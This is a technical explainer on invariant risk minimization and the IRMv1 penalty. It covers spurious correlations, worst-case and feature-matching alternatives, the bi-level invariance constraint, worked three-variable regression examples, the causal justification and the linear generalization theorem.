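# Invariant Risk Minimization and the IRMv1 Gradient Penalty

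## Why models rely on correlations that do not last

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a machine learning method that trains a model on data from several settings so that its predictions still hold in settings it was not trained on. Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed it in the 2019 paper *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The method looks for features of the input for which the same prediction rule is the best available rule in every setting. Finding such features exactly is a hard optimization problem, so in practice developers use an approximation, IRMv1, which adds a gradient penalty for each setting to the usual training objective.

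Suppose a model is trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. If almost all the cows stand on green pasture and almost all the camels on sand, a model that only detects green will be right most of the time. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) describes how learning systems rely on this correlation and do not discover the shapes that distinguish a cow. Such a model makes mistakes when the background changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reports that image classifiers can miss a cow on a beach and can label a lush hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

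Ordinary testing does not reveal the mistake. A developer usually sets aside a random part of the photographs as a test set, and the cows in those photographs also stand on grass. Both the rule "green means cow" and a rule based on the animal's shape pass such a test. A larger collection of photographs may not help either, since real cows mostly graze on grass. Geirhos and colleagues also discuss a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had become very good at identifying the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then predict the diagnosis reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

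### Environments, risk and ordinary training

In the vocabulary of IRM, each of those hospitals is an environment: a setting that supplies data, with its own probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y. A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction lies from the label, for example by the square of the difference. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its average loss there:

Rᵉ(f) = Eᵉ[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

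Ordinary training pools the data from all environments, without distinguishing between them, and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, calls this principle empirical risk minimization (ERM) and gives least squares as one instance. The true risk cannot be computed because the distribution is unknown, but the average loss on a sample is easy to compute and comes close to the true risk if the sample is large enough for the flexibility of the model. However, Vapnik assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution, so the argument justifies trusting the model only on new cases from that distribution.

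The predictor has two parts. The representation, written Φ, turns an input into features, and the classifier, written w, turns those features into a prediction (w is called a classifier even when the prediction is a number and not a class). In the cow example, Φ might pass on the background color, the animal's outline, or both. Background color is a spurious feature, meaning one whose relation to the label changes between environments. A cow's outline goes with the label "cow" on a beach as well as in a field.

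### A regression with three variables

Photographs are awkward to calculate with. Arjovsky and his co-authors therefore illustrate the problem with a regression in which one can work out everything by hand. It has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y:

- X₁ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s.
- Y equals X₁ plus Gaussian noise of variance s.
- X₂ equals Y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1.

Only s differs between environments. X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of Y, so X₁ corresponds to the cow's shape and X₂ to the pasture. We can fit a separate least-squares regression in each of two training environments, one with s = 10 and one with s = 20.

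A regression on X₁ alone has a best coefficient of 1 in both environments, because Y is X₁ plus noise and the size of the noise does not affect the coefficient. A regression on X₂ alone has a best coefficient equal to the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂. This is 2s/(2s + 1), which depends on s. A regression on both inputs in effect combines two estimates of Y. The error in X₁ has variance s, and the error in X₂ is independent and has variance 1. The best combination weights each estimate in proportion to the inverse of its error variance, which gives X₁ a coefficient of 1/(s + 1) and X₂ a coefficient of s/(s + 1).

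| Inputs | Coefficients at s = 10 | Coefficients at s = 20 | Risk at s = 10 | Risk at s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

(That the risk equals the coefficient on X₂ in the lower two rows is no misprint. It follows from the noise in X₂ having variance 1.)

Only the regression on X₁ has the same solution in both environments. It is also by far the least accurate of the three, and this is why pooling the data favors X₂. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, substituting the definitions of Y and X₂ gives the risk in any environment:

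R(a, b) = s·[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

The expression is linear in s, so averaging the risk over equal amounts of data from s = 10 and s = 20 gives the same function as a single environment with s = 15. ERM therefore gives X₁ a coefficient of 1/16 and X₂ a coefficient of 15/16. The average risk is then 0.94, compared with 15 for a predictor that uses X₁ alone. This choice is correct by ERM's criterion, which is to minimize average risk, and more data from the same two environments would lead to the same coefficients.

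Whether the choice does harm depends on what changes later. If s rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the pooled predictor has a risk of about 4.8 and X₁ alone a risk of 1,000, so using the spurious feature still gives the lower risk. If s falls to 0.1, X₁ alone does better, with a risk of 0.1 against 0.88 for the pooled predictor. The largest losses come when the link between Y and X₂ breaks. Randomly shuffling the values of X₂ among the examples in the environment with s = 10 raises the pooled predictor's risk from 0.92 to about 37, while the risk of X₁ alone remains 10. The case for using X₁ alone therefore depends on expecting such breaks. The training data provide only weak evidence of them, in the small change of the X₂ coefficient from 0.952 to 0.976.

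Aubin and colleagues use this kind of shuffling as a test. They built a version of the regression with five inputs in the role of X₁, five in the role of X₂ and three environments with different noise levels. They trained on 10,000 examples from each environment, then measured the error with the spurious inputs shuffled. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" by running ERM on data in which the spurious inputs were already random, which made them easy to ignore. In the least noisy environment, ordinary ERM had a mean squared error of 1.62, against 0.05 for the oracle. The gap was proportionally smaller in the two noisier environments, where the errors were 14.25 against 11.27 and 24.22 against 19.93.

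In the regression, the model relies on X₂ because it is the more accurate input. In the cow example, the animal's shape would in principle be enough to classify every image, but a model can still rely on a spurious feature because it is easier to learn. Aubin and colleagues imitate this in a small linear problem whose background features match the animal in 95%, 97% or 99% of cases, depending on the environment. The animal features separate the classes, but they are a hundred times smaller in scale, so a classifier needs large weights to use them, and gradient descent has difficulty reaching such weights. When the backgrounds were shuffled, ERM misclassified between 40% and 47% of the examples, while the oracle misclassified none. Nagarajan et al., in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on similarly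 easy tasks and traced the failures to geometric and statistical skews that spurious correlations produce in the data.

### Training for the worst environment

One older remedy is to minimize the highest risk in any training environment instead of the average risk, so that good performance in some environments cannot make up for poor performance in another. This is a form of distributionally robust optimization.

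In the regression, minimizing the worst risk across environments produces a slightly heavier reliance on X₂ than ERM does. The risk never decreases as s grows, so the environment with s = 20 always has the highest risk or ties for it, and minimizing the worst risk means fitting that environment alone. The resulting weights are 0.048 on X₁ and 0.952 on X₂. Subtracting a fixed allowance for noise from each risk before taking the maximum might make the comparison fairer to the noisier environment, but it does not fix the approach, for a more general reason.

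Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, show that if the loss is convex and the set of models is convex and compact, the worst-case solution also minimizes the average risk under some weighting of the groups. Worst-case training is then a way of choosing weights. In the regression, any weighting of the two environments is equivalent to a single environment with s between 10 and 20, so the coefficient on X₂ stays between 0.909 and 0.952, and no weighting brings it near zero. The equivalence can fail for non-convex losses, which are normal with neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the worst-case solution has a maximum loss of 0.6, while minimizing any weighted average gives a maximum loss of 1.0. Even then, the worst-case objective includes only losses in the training groups and mixtures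 of them.

The method can work very well when those groups include cases that contradict the spurious correlation. Sagawa and colleagues placed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land, usually matching the bird to its habitat, and treated each combination of bird and background as a group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. A network trained with standard ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in its worst group. Worst-group training did no better at first, because a large network fits every training image almost perfectly, which leaves no poorly fitted group to improve. After the researchers added a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%, against 21.3% for ERM with the same penalty. This improvement was possible because the training set included 56 waterbirds that a background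 detector gets wrong, and the researchers knew which images they were. The two environments of the regression contain no such group, since X₂ is an excellent predictor in both.

### Forcing features to have the same distribution

The other older remedy is to learn features that look the same in every environment, on the reasoning that a classifier trained on them in one environment should also work in the next. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a widely applicable method. It trains a network with two outputs, one that predicts the label and one that predicts which environment the example came from. Training adjusts the shared features to help the label prediction and hinder the environment prediction, using a layer that reverses the sign of the gradient coming back from the environment predictor. Ganin, Ustinova and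 colleagues designed the method for a somewhat different task, in which the developer has labeled data from a source environment and unlabeled data from the target environment, but one can apply the same matching to several training environments.

In the regression, the variance of X₁ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so strict matching forbids the use of X₁, the one input with a stable relation to Y. Aubin and colleagues rule out domain-adversarial methods for their version of the problem on these grounds. Strict matching also excludes every other linear feature that contains information, because aX₁ + bX₂ has variance s·[(a + b)² + b²] + b², which is equal at s = 10 and s = 20 only if a and b are both zero.

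Some non-linear features do have the same distribution in both environments, but the best prediction from them can still differ, because matching only constrains how often each feature value occurs, not what it implies about the label. For example, the sign of X₁ is positive half the time in both environments, yet the average of Y among the positive cases is about 2.5 at s = 10 and about 3.6 at s = 20.

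*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of this second difficulty. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. The rule "1 if the input lies between −1/2 and 3/2" labels every input correctly in both environments. Shifting the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match perfectly, but their labels are now opposite. Any classifier on the shifted inputs must be wrong in one environment wherever it is right in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1.

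A further conflict arises when label frequencies differ between environments. If cows make up 30% of the photographs in one environment and 70% in another, a classifier on perfectly matched features must predict "cow" equally often in both, so its two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind, which is looser than the count in this example but also covers features that match only in part. In their experiments with domain-adversarial networks on three collections of digit images with different label frequencies, accuracy on the target collection rose in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source data kept improving. This agrees with the theory, but the collections also differ in appearance, so label frequencies may not be the whole explanation.

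## The objective: one classifier optimal in every environment

Unlike feature matching, IRM allows a feature value to be common in one environment and rare in another, but the best prediction from it has to be the same in both. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turn this into a definition. A representation Φ elicits an invariant predictor if a single classifier w has the lowest possible risk on Φ in every environment:

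Rᵉ(w∘Φ) ≤ Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) for every alternative classifier w̄ and every environment e

The complete predictor w∘Φ applies Φ, then w. Two people might each build a cow detector, one from photographs taken in Ireland and the other from photographs taken in India. They should arrive at the same rule if they receive only the animals' outlines, but they will arrive at different rules if they receive only the background colors, because Indian cows stand on city streets more often.

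Many representations can meet this condition. IRM asks for the one with the lowest total risk:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄, for every training environment e

The first line is the upper level of the problem and is the same as in ordinary training, except for how much weight each environment gets. The second line is the lower level, which consists of one further minimization per environment. This nesting makes IRM a bi-level problem.

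The lower level requires w to be optimal in each environment separately. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) explicitly rules out the easy misreading that w is fit to the pooled data. If the representation is X₂ from the regression, pooling gives it a coefficient of 0.968, which lies between the best coefficients for the two environments. That is a sensible compromise, but it is optimal in neither environment. No single w is optimal in both, so X₂ is excluded, however low its risk. When a representation does satisfy the constraint, the constraint usually determines w as well, so the upper level is in effect a choice among representations.

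With a single training environment, the constraint does not change the solution, because Φ can pass on the whole input and w can be the best predictor from it. The same is true with several environments if the expected label given the full input is the same in all of them, so IRM and ERM then have the same exact solution. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that this is common where people label data by looking at the input, as in image classification. The constraint can still matter there if a model has not reached the optimum. For example, a classifier that uses only the background violates the constraint whenever the background's reliability varies across environments, even if a perfect classifier exists.

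### What the constraint requires of the data

The definition requires comparing w with every possible alternative, which nobody can do directly. For the usual loss functions, it reduces to a condition on averages. Suppose first that the loss is squared error and w can be any function.

Sort the cases in environment e by the value h that Φ assigns to them. The risk is then an average, over these groups, of the mean squared error within each group. Because w may be any function, its output for one group places no limit on its output for another, and we can minimize the error in each group separately. Write mᵉ(h) for the average label in the group, Eᵉ[Y | Φ(X) = h]. A prediction c for the whole group has the error

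Eᵉ[(c − Y)² | Φ(X) = h] = (c − mᵉ(h))² + Varᵉ(Y | Φ(X) = h)

The variance does not depend on c, and the first term is zero only at c = mᵉ(h). So w is optimal in environment e exactly when w(h) = mᵉ(h) for all values h that occur there, except possibly a set with probability zero.

If one w is optimal in environments e and e′, it must equal both mᵉ(h) and mᵉ′(h) at any value that occurs in both, so these averages agree. The converse holds too. If the averages agree wherever two environments overlap, let w(h) be the shared average, or the only available average if h occurs in just one environment. This w is optimal everywhere. The constraint therefore means:

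Eᵉ[Y | Φ(X) = h] = Eᵉ′[Y | Φ(X) = h] for all pairs of environments e, e′ and every h that occurs in both

Arjovsky and colleagues state this equivalence, and Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, write out the proof. Their version compares the environments in pairs, which matters when there are more than two. With three environments, for example, a value that occurs in only the first two must still have the same average label in both.

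For a yes-or-no label and the logarithmic loss, which charges a classifier minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, only the minimization within a group changes. Let p be the fraction of positive labels in the group and let the classifier output log-odds c, which correspond to the probability σ(c) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ). The expected loss is

−p·log σ(c) − (1 − p)·log(1 − σ(c))

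and its derivative with respect to c is σ(c) − p. The minimum lies where σ(c) = p, so the best classifier outputs the observed frequency. Equal frequencies and equal average labels are the same thing when the label has two values, and the conclusion stands.

If p is 0 or 1, for instance because an outline makes it certain that the animal is a cow, the best c is infinite and no minimizer exists. Kamath and colleagues fix the definition by requiring that, for every ε > 0, some w comes within ε of the lowest risk in all environments at once.

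With several classes, the probability of each class has to agree across environments. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes this condition as a conditional independence: given Φ(X), the label is independent of the environment. With squared error, only the average has to agree. In the regression, Y scatters around X₁ with variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so someone who knows X₁ can still learn from the environment how far Y is likely to lie from X₁. X₁ therefore meets the condition on averages but not the stricter one on whole distributions. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, adopt the stricter definition for their proofs. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, list several successors to IRM that also require more than equal averages.

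### Which features pass in the regression

We can now test any representation in the three-variable regression by comparing two averages. Among cases with X₁ = x, the average of Y is x whatever the noise level, so X₁ passes. Among cases with X₂ = x, it is 0.952x in one environment and 0.976x in the other, so X₂ fails. (All the variables are Gaussian, which makes these averages exactly linear, and a more flexible w would not change the result.)

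| Representation | Average of Y at s = 10 | Average of Y at s = 20 | Passes | Lowest summed risk with one w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | yes | 30 |
| X₂ | 0.952·X₂ | 0.976·X₂ | no | 1.94 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091·X₁ + 0.909·X₂ | 0.048·X₁ + 0.952·X₂ | no | 1.88 |
| X₂ − 2X₁ | 0 | 0 | yes | 60 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | yes | 60 |

A constant representation puts every case into one group, so it passes whenever the average label is the same in every environment. Here the average is zero in both. The feature X₂ − 2X₁ is just as useless, because the best prediction from it is also zero in both environments. It equals the noise in Y, minus X₁, plus the noise in X₂. The first two terms have equal variance and opposite signs, so their covariances with Y cancel.

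Arjovsky and colleagues note that a regression on no features is invariant but predicts poorly, and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that a representation with empty output also satisfies the constraint. Imposing only the constraint could therefore produce a model that ignores its input. The upper level prevents this here by minimizing summed risk. Among the representations that satisfy the constraint, X₁ has a summed risk of 30 and the two useless ones have 60, so IRM selects X₁. The pooled predictor has a far lower risk, but it doesn't satisfy the constraint.

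A constant representation does not always satisfy the invariance condition. If 30% of the examples are cows in one environment and 70% in another, w would have to output 0.3 in the first and 0.7 in the second to be optimal in both, which is impossible because it receives the same feature value in each.

Up to rescaling, the table contains every linear representation that satisfies the constraint. A non-linear Φ can group the values of X₁ and X₂ so that the averages coincide at s = 10 and s = 20 but not at other noise levels. Such a Φ can achieve a lower risk than X₁, so selecting X₁ in this example depends on restricting Φ as well as on the constraint.

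### Which classifiers may compete

So far w could be any function. In a neural network it is often just the last layer, and this changes the constraint, because w then only has to beat the alternatives in its own class. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) makes this dependence explicit by attaching a class of classifiers and a class of representations to the set of permitted solutions. With squared error, the conditions in each environment e are as follows:

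- **All functions:** Eᵉ[w(h) − Y | Φ(X) = h] = 0 for every value h that occurs. The errors average to zero within every group. This is exact invariance.
- **Linear functions:** Eᵉ[(w·Φ(X) − Y)·Φᵢ(X)] = 0 for each feature Φᵢ. The errors, multiplied by any one feature, average to zero over the whole environment.
- **A single scalar:** Eᵉ[(f(X) − Y)·f(X)] = 0, where f is the model's complete output. The only competitors are rescaled versions of f. This is scalar invariance.

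Permitting more classifiers makes the constraint stricter because a shared w is disqualified if any permitted classifier performs better in even one environment.

If Φ is unrestricted, the linear and scalar tests accept the same predictors, as Kamath and colleagues prove for squared and logistic loss. This holds even though a linear classifier on ten features has to satisfy ten equations in each environment and a scalar only one. Suppose w is the best linear classifier on Φ in every environment. If multiplying its output by some number c reduced the risk in any environment, c·w would be a better linear classifier there, which contradicts the assumption. So the predictor also passes the scalar test. Conversely, if a predictor f passes the scalar test, Φ can output f(X) as one feature and zero for the other nine, whose equations then hold automatically. A linear classifier on this Φ can only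 rescale f, so f passes the linear test too.

A predictor can pass the test for linear classifiers and fail it for all functions. Suppose Φ outputs zero for every photograph in the two environments with 30% and 70% cows. Every linear classifier without a constant term then predicts zero, so all of them are equally good and the linear test is satisfied. An unrestricted w could output 0.3 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second, so the exact test fails. Arjovsky and colleagues use this kind of example and expected the risk term to rule out such null predictors, but they left open whether other non-invariant predictors might remain. Kamath and colleagues later found a problem with two binary inputs in which the scalar version of IRM selects a predictor that relies on the spurious input even more than ERM does.

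A narrow class can also cause the opposite error and reject a good feature, if Φ and w together cannot express the stable relation. Arjovsky and colleagues give the case Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that depends on the environment. If Φ and w must both be linear, the best coefficient on X is zero in every environment, and the only invariant predictor is the null one. If either Φ or w may be nonlinear, it can do the squaring while the other leaves its input unchanged, which gives zero error in all environments.

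### Environments that do not overlap

The derivation compares averages only at values that occur in more than one environment. If a representation has no such values, it satisfies the constraint whatever the labels are. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the shifted inputs overlap completely but have opposite labels, so the constraint rightly rejects them. The original inputs do not overlap at all, so the constraint accepts them.

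This can defeat the purpose of the method. Suppose each case in the regression has a third input that identifies its environment, like the metal token that identified the hospital in an X-ray scan, and let Φ pass on all three inputs. An unrestricted w can use the token to apply the weights 0.091 and 0.909 in the first environment and 0.048 and 0.952 in the second. This w is optimal in both, so the constraint holds exactly. The summed risk is 1.86, slightly below the 1.88 of the pooled predictor and far below the 30 of X₁. IRM would therefore choose a predictor that relies almost entirely on X₂, and the training data would not determine its behavior for any case with a new token.

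Arjovsky and colleagues discuss disjoint environments in the dialogue that closes their paper. One of their proposals is to assume that w has a simple form, such as a linear one, so that a relation estimated in one region also applies in others. This helps if Φ passes the three inputs on unchanged, because a linear w has only one set of weights for X₁ and X₂, and no single set is optimal in both environments.

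However, the assumption restricts w and leaves Φ free. A flexible Φ can use the token to output the final prediction for each environment. Among cases with the same prediction h, the average of Y is then h in both environments, so w only has to leave the output unchanged. This Φ passes the scalar, linear and exact tests, although its values overlap completely across the two environments. Overlap in the representation is therefore not a sufficient safeguard when the inputs reveal the environment. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and others that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the environments themselves overlap substantially.

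### Why the problem is hard to solve

To test a candidate Φ, a developer has to solve the lower-level problem separately in each environment and check whether the solutions share a w. For a linear w with squared error, each solution has a formula. For a neural network, each solution requires a training run, which has to be repeated after even a small change in Φ. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) attributes the difficulty to these several minimizations, which depend on one another and need a joint solution. In a bi-level problem with a single lower-level task, one can solve that task for any Φ and use the result in the upper level. Here, most choices of Φ have no w that is optimal in every environment, and failure doesn't show which nearby Φ would pass.

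Even when the lower level is easy, the set of permitted predictors can have an awkward shape. In the regression, scalar invariance requires a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ to satisfy

s·[(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b² = 0

for both s = 10 and s = 20. Each equation describes an ellipse in the plane of the coefficients a and b. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket must be zero. Then b² must be zero as well, and what remains is a² − a = 0. The two ellipses touch at exactly two points: a = 0, which predicts zero for every case, and a = 1, which is the predictor X₁. Nothing between them is permitted. At a = 0.5, for example, doubling the output would reduce the risk in both environments.

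A search that starts at the null predictor therefore cannot move to X₁ in small steps without violating the constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the same thing happens with more inputs, where the ellipses become ellipsoids whose intersection can consist of several separate pieces, one of them containing the null predictor. The result of a local search then depends on where it starts. This is one reason developers replace the constraint with a gradient penalty, which lets the search pass through predictors that violate it.

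Finite data make the exact constraint even harder to apply. With 10,000 examples per environment, the estimated coefficient on X₁ typically misses its true value of 1 by about 0.01, and by a different amount in each environment. Chance alone can therefore make the X₁ coefficients differ by more than half the true gap of 0.023 between the X₂ coefficients. A linear test that requires coefficients to be exactly equal across environments would reject both inputs. Kamath and colleagues consider it extremely likely that no predictor satisfies the constraint when it is applied literally to a sample. They suggest allowing the risk of w to exceed the lowest risk by a small margin in each environment, but leave open how to implement this for non-linear classifiers.

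## The causal argument and the conditions for transfer to new environments

The IRM constraint applies only to the training environments, so a model can satisfy it and still fail in a new hospital or pasture. Arjovsky and colleagues give a causal argument for expecting transfer. Roughly, the relation between a label and its causes stays the same under many changes of circumstance, so a prediction rule that works equally well in several environments probably relies on such a relation and should keep working in others.

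### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation model describes how each variable in a system gets its value. Every variable has one equation, which computes it from its direct causes (its "parents") and a noise term. The arrows from causes to effects must not form a cycle. The three-variable regression is such a model:

X₁ ← N₁

Y ← X₁ + N_Y

X₂ ← Y + N₂

N₁ and N_Y have variance s, and N₂ has variance 1. The direction of the arrows matters because Y = X₂ − N₂ is algebraically equivalent to the third line, X₂ = Y + N₂, but wrongly implies that changing X₂ by hand would change Y. In the camel and cow example, putting a meadow behind a camel changes the background but not the animal.

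An intervention replaces one or more of these equations, for example by changing a noise variance, altering a coefficient or fixing a variable at a constant. Shuffling X₂ among the examples amounts to replacing the third equation with one that does not contain Y. Each environment is the same system under a different intervention.

Some restriction on new environments is necessary, because no predictor could transfer to one in which Y ← −X₁ + N_Y. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore admit only valid interventions. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate the definition of a valid intervention as three conditions: the graph stays free of cycles, the average of Y given its parents does not change, and the variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range. Everything else may change arbitrarily.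 Moving from s = 10 to s = 20 is therefore valid, even though it makes Y noisier.

### From causes to stability and back

The argument assumes that all environments, including future ones, differ only by valid interventions. Such interventions leave the average of Y given its parents unchanged, so the best prediction of Y from its parents is the same in every environment. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, proves a version for whole conditional distributions, calls the proof trivial and traces the observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

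A stable prediction can still be a poor one, so the argument also needs a claim about risk. Suppose the noise in Y has the same variance in all environments. One valid intervention makes all the other inputs uninformative about Y once its parents are known. In that environment, no predictor has lower risk than the one that uses only the parents, whose risk is the variance of the noise. Its risk is the same in every other environment, so no predictor has a lower maximum risk. A predictor that gives any weight to X₂ has no upper limit on its risk, because an intervention can set X₂ to an arbitrarily large constant.

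Unlimited interventions are an extreme assumption. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the result for linear models with bounded changes. It allows every distribution in which the relation between Y and the important inputs holds, the variance of Y given those inputs is at most σ², and the mean square of each input is also at most σ². The invariant coefficients then have a worst-case risk of σ², and any coefficients at distance δ from them have a worst-case risk of at least σ²(1 + δ²). If future changes are milder than the assumed class allows, the causal predictor may no longer be the best choice. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) bounds the gap between the causal function and the worst-case optimum in such cases, but the gap can be greater than zero. The regression with s = 1,000 is a similar case, in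 which the equation for X₂ remained intact and the pooled predictor did far better than X₁.

If predictions from causes are stable, then searching for stable predictions might reveal the causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced this idea in 2016 as invariant causal prediction, which tests every subset of the inputs for a stable conditional distribution of Y and keeps only the inputs that belong to all the subsets that pass. If each test has an error rate of at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, all the inputs it keeps are direct causes. Bühlmann describes an application to 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 measurements from normal yeast and 1,479 from strains with one gene deleted. The method reported only eight significant effects, and six of them were genuine strong effects of a deletion. IRM also searches for stability, but it uses Φ to construct features instead of selecting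 from the inputs, because single pixels are poor candidates for causes.

The first premise can fail in ordinary circumstances. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) gives the example of hospitals with different diagnostic criteria. The same patient might receive a different label in each hospital, so the label's own equation varies and in general no representation makes the label independent of the hospital. Given enough data and a technical assumption called faithfulness, invariant causal prediction reports no causes in this situation, so it at least avoids naming false ones.

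### An invariant predictor that uses an effect

Stability across environments does not guarantee that a predictor uses only causes of Y, even when every premise of the argument holds. If the regression is changed so that N_Y and N₂ both have variance 1 in all environments and only the variance of X₁ differs, then X₁ and X₂ are equally good estimates of Y with independent errors. The best combination is ½X₁ + ½X₂, whatever the variance of X₁. No function of the two inputs does better in any environment, so this predictor satisfies the exact constraint. Its error is ½N_Y − ½N₂, so its risk is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, compared with 1 for X₁ alone. IRM therefore selects this predictor, as ERM would, although X₂ is an effect of Y.

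Suppose the variance of the noise in X₂ rises to 9 at test time. This is a valid intervention because it does not change the equation for Y.

| Predictor | Risk in training | Risk when N₂ has variance 9 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| ½X₁ + ½X₂ | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Adding more training environments that differ only in the variance of X₁ would not help, because even a thousand of them would lead to the same half-and-half predictor. Adding a single environment with a noisier X₂ would be enough. If the noise in X₂ has variance 9, the best weights in that environment are 0.9 on X₁ and 0.1 on X₂. The half-and-half predictor then violates the constraint, and the only linear predictors that still satisfy it are X₁ and the null predictor.

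Invariant causal prediction gets this example right. The sets {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} both pass its test, and it keeps only X₁, the input they share. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (2020) proves more generally that a direct cause the experimenter has intervened on belongs to every stable set. However, keeping only X₁ gives a risk of 1, when 0.5 was achievable. IRM chooses {X₁, X₂} instead, because its upper level minimizes risk.

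Whether that is a mistake depends on which interventions occur after training. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define the "stable blanket", a set of inputs that contains the direct causes of Y and can also contain effects of Y whose own equations stay the same. They prove that it gives the lowest squared error among regressions that generalize to the new environments in their model. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, consider people who react to the predictor. For example, an insurer publishes a pricing formula, and customers change their cars to get a lower premium. Extra safety features make a claim less likely, while a new color only changes the quote. For two common types of customer objective, a predictor based on the stable blanket does at least as well as one based on the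 direct causes. Further conditions guarantee that it also minimizes the worst-case risk, but without them it may not. The insurer also has to know which variables customers can change, and IRM's only information about this is what varies in its training data.

Invariance can also arise by coincidence, even when the equation for the effect changes between environments. In an example from Fan and colleagues, X₁ and N_Y have variance ½, N₂ has variance 1, and X₂ ← kY + N₂, where k varies between environments. The best coefficient on X₂ alone is k/(k² + 1), which equals 0.4 both at k = 2 and at k = ½. In these two environments, X₁ and 0.4X₂ both satisfy the constraint and have a summed risk of 1, so they score equally under the IRM objective. At k = −1, the risk is still 0.5 for X₁ but 2.12 for 0.4X₂.

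A third environment with almost any other k would expose this coincidence. But with many spurious features, an optimizer can combine them until the numbers match, and ruling out every such combination takes more environments.

### The linear generalization theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that enough sufficiently different environments rule them out in a linear model. The label is Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ is a set of hidden features and ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁ in every environment. Other hidden features, Z₂, may be related to ε in any way. The developer sees only X, a list of d numbers that mixes Z₁ and Z₂ linearly, and some linear map must recover Z₁ from X. The desired predictor is then linear in X with coefficients v*, so Y = v*·X + ε.

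Let Φ be a matrix of rank r > 0, which means that it passes on r independent combinations of the inputs. The theorem states that if the training environments lie in linear general position of degree r, then any such Φ with a w that is optimal in all training environments is invariant in every environment of the model. General position has two parts:

- The number of training environments is greater than d − r + d/r.
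- For every non-zero vector x, the vectors Eᵉ[XXᵀ]x − Eᵉ[Xε], one per environment, span a space of more than d − r dimensions.

The proof is short. Write v for the coefficients of the complete predictor, v = Φᵀw. In each environment, optimality of w means that the errors are uncorrelated with the features, or Φ(Eᵉ[XXᵀ]v − Eᵉ[XY]) = 0. Substituting Y = v*·X + ε turns this into

Φ(Eᵉ[XXᵀ](v − v*) − Eᵉ[Xε]) = 0

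A matrix of rank r has a (d − r)-dimensional null space, so the vectors in the large bracket must all lie in that space. If v differed from v*, general position with x = v − v* would imply that they do not all lie there. So v = v*.

With ten inputs (d = 10), the first condition requires 2 environments when Φ has rank 10, 14 when it has rank 2 and 20 when it has rank 1. If Φ is free, the relevant number is 20, because any linear predictor can use a rank-1 Φ that outputs only the final prediction. Ahuja and colleagues summarize the requirement as more than 2d environments. Fan and colleagues consider even d environments impractical, and that seems right for images, where d runs to thousands.

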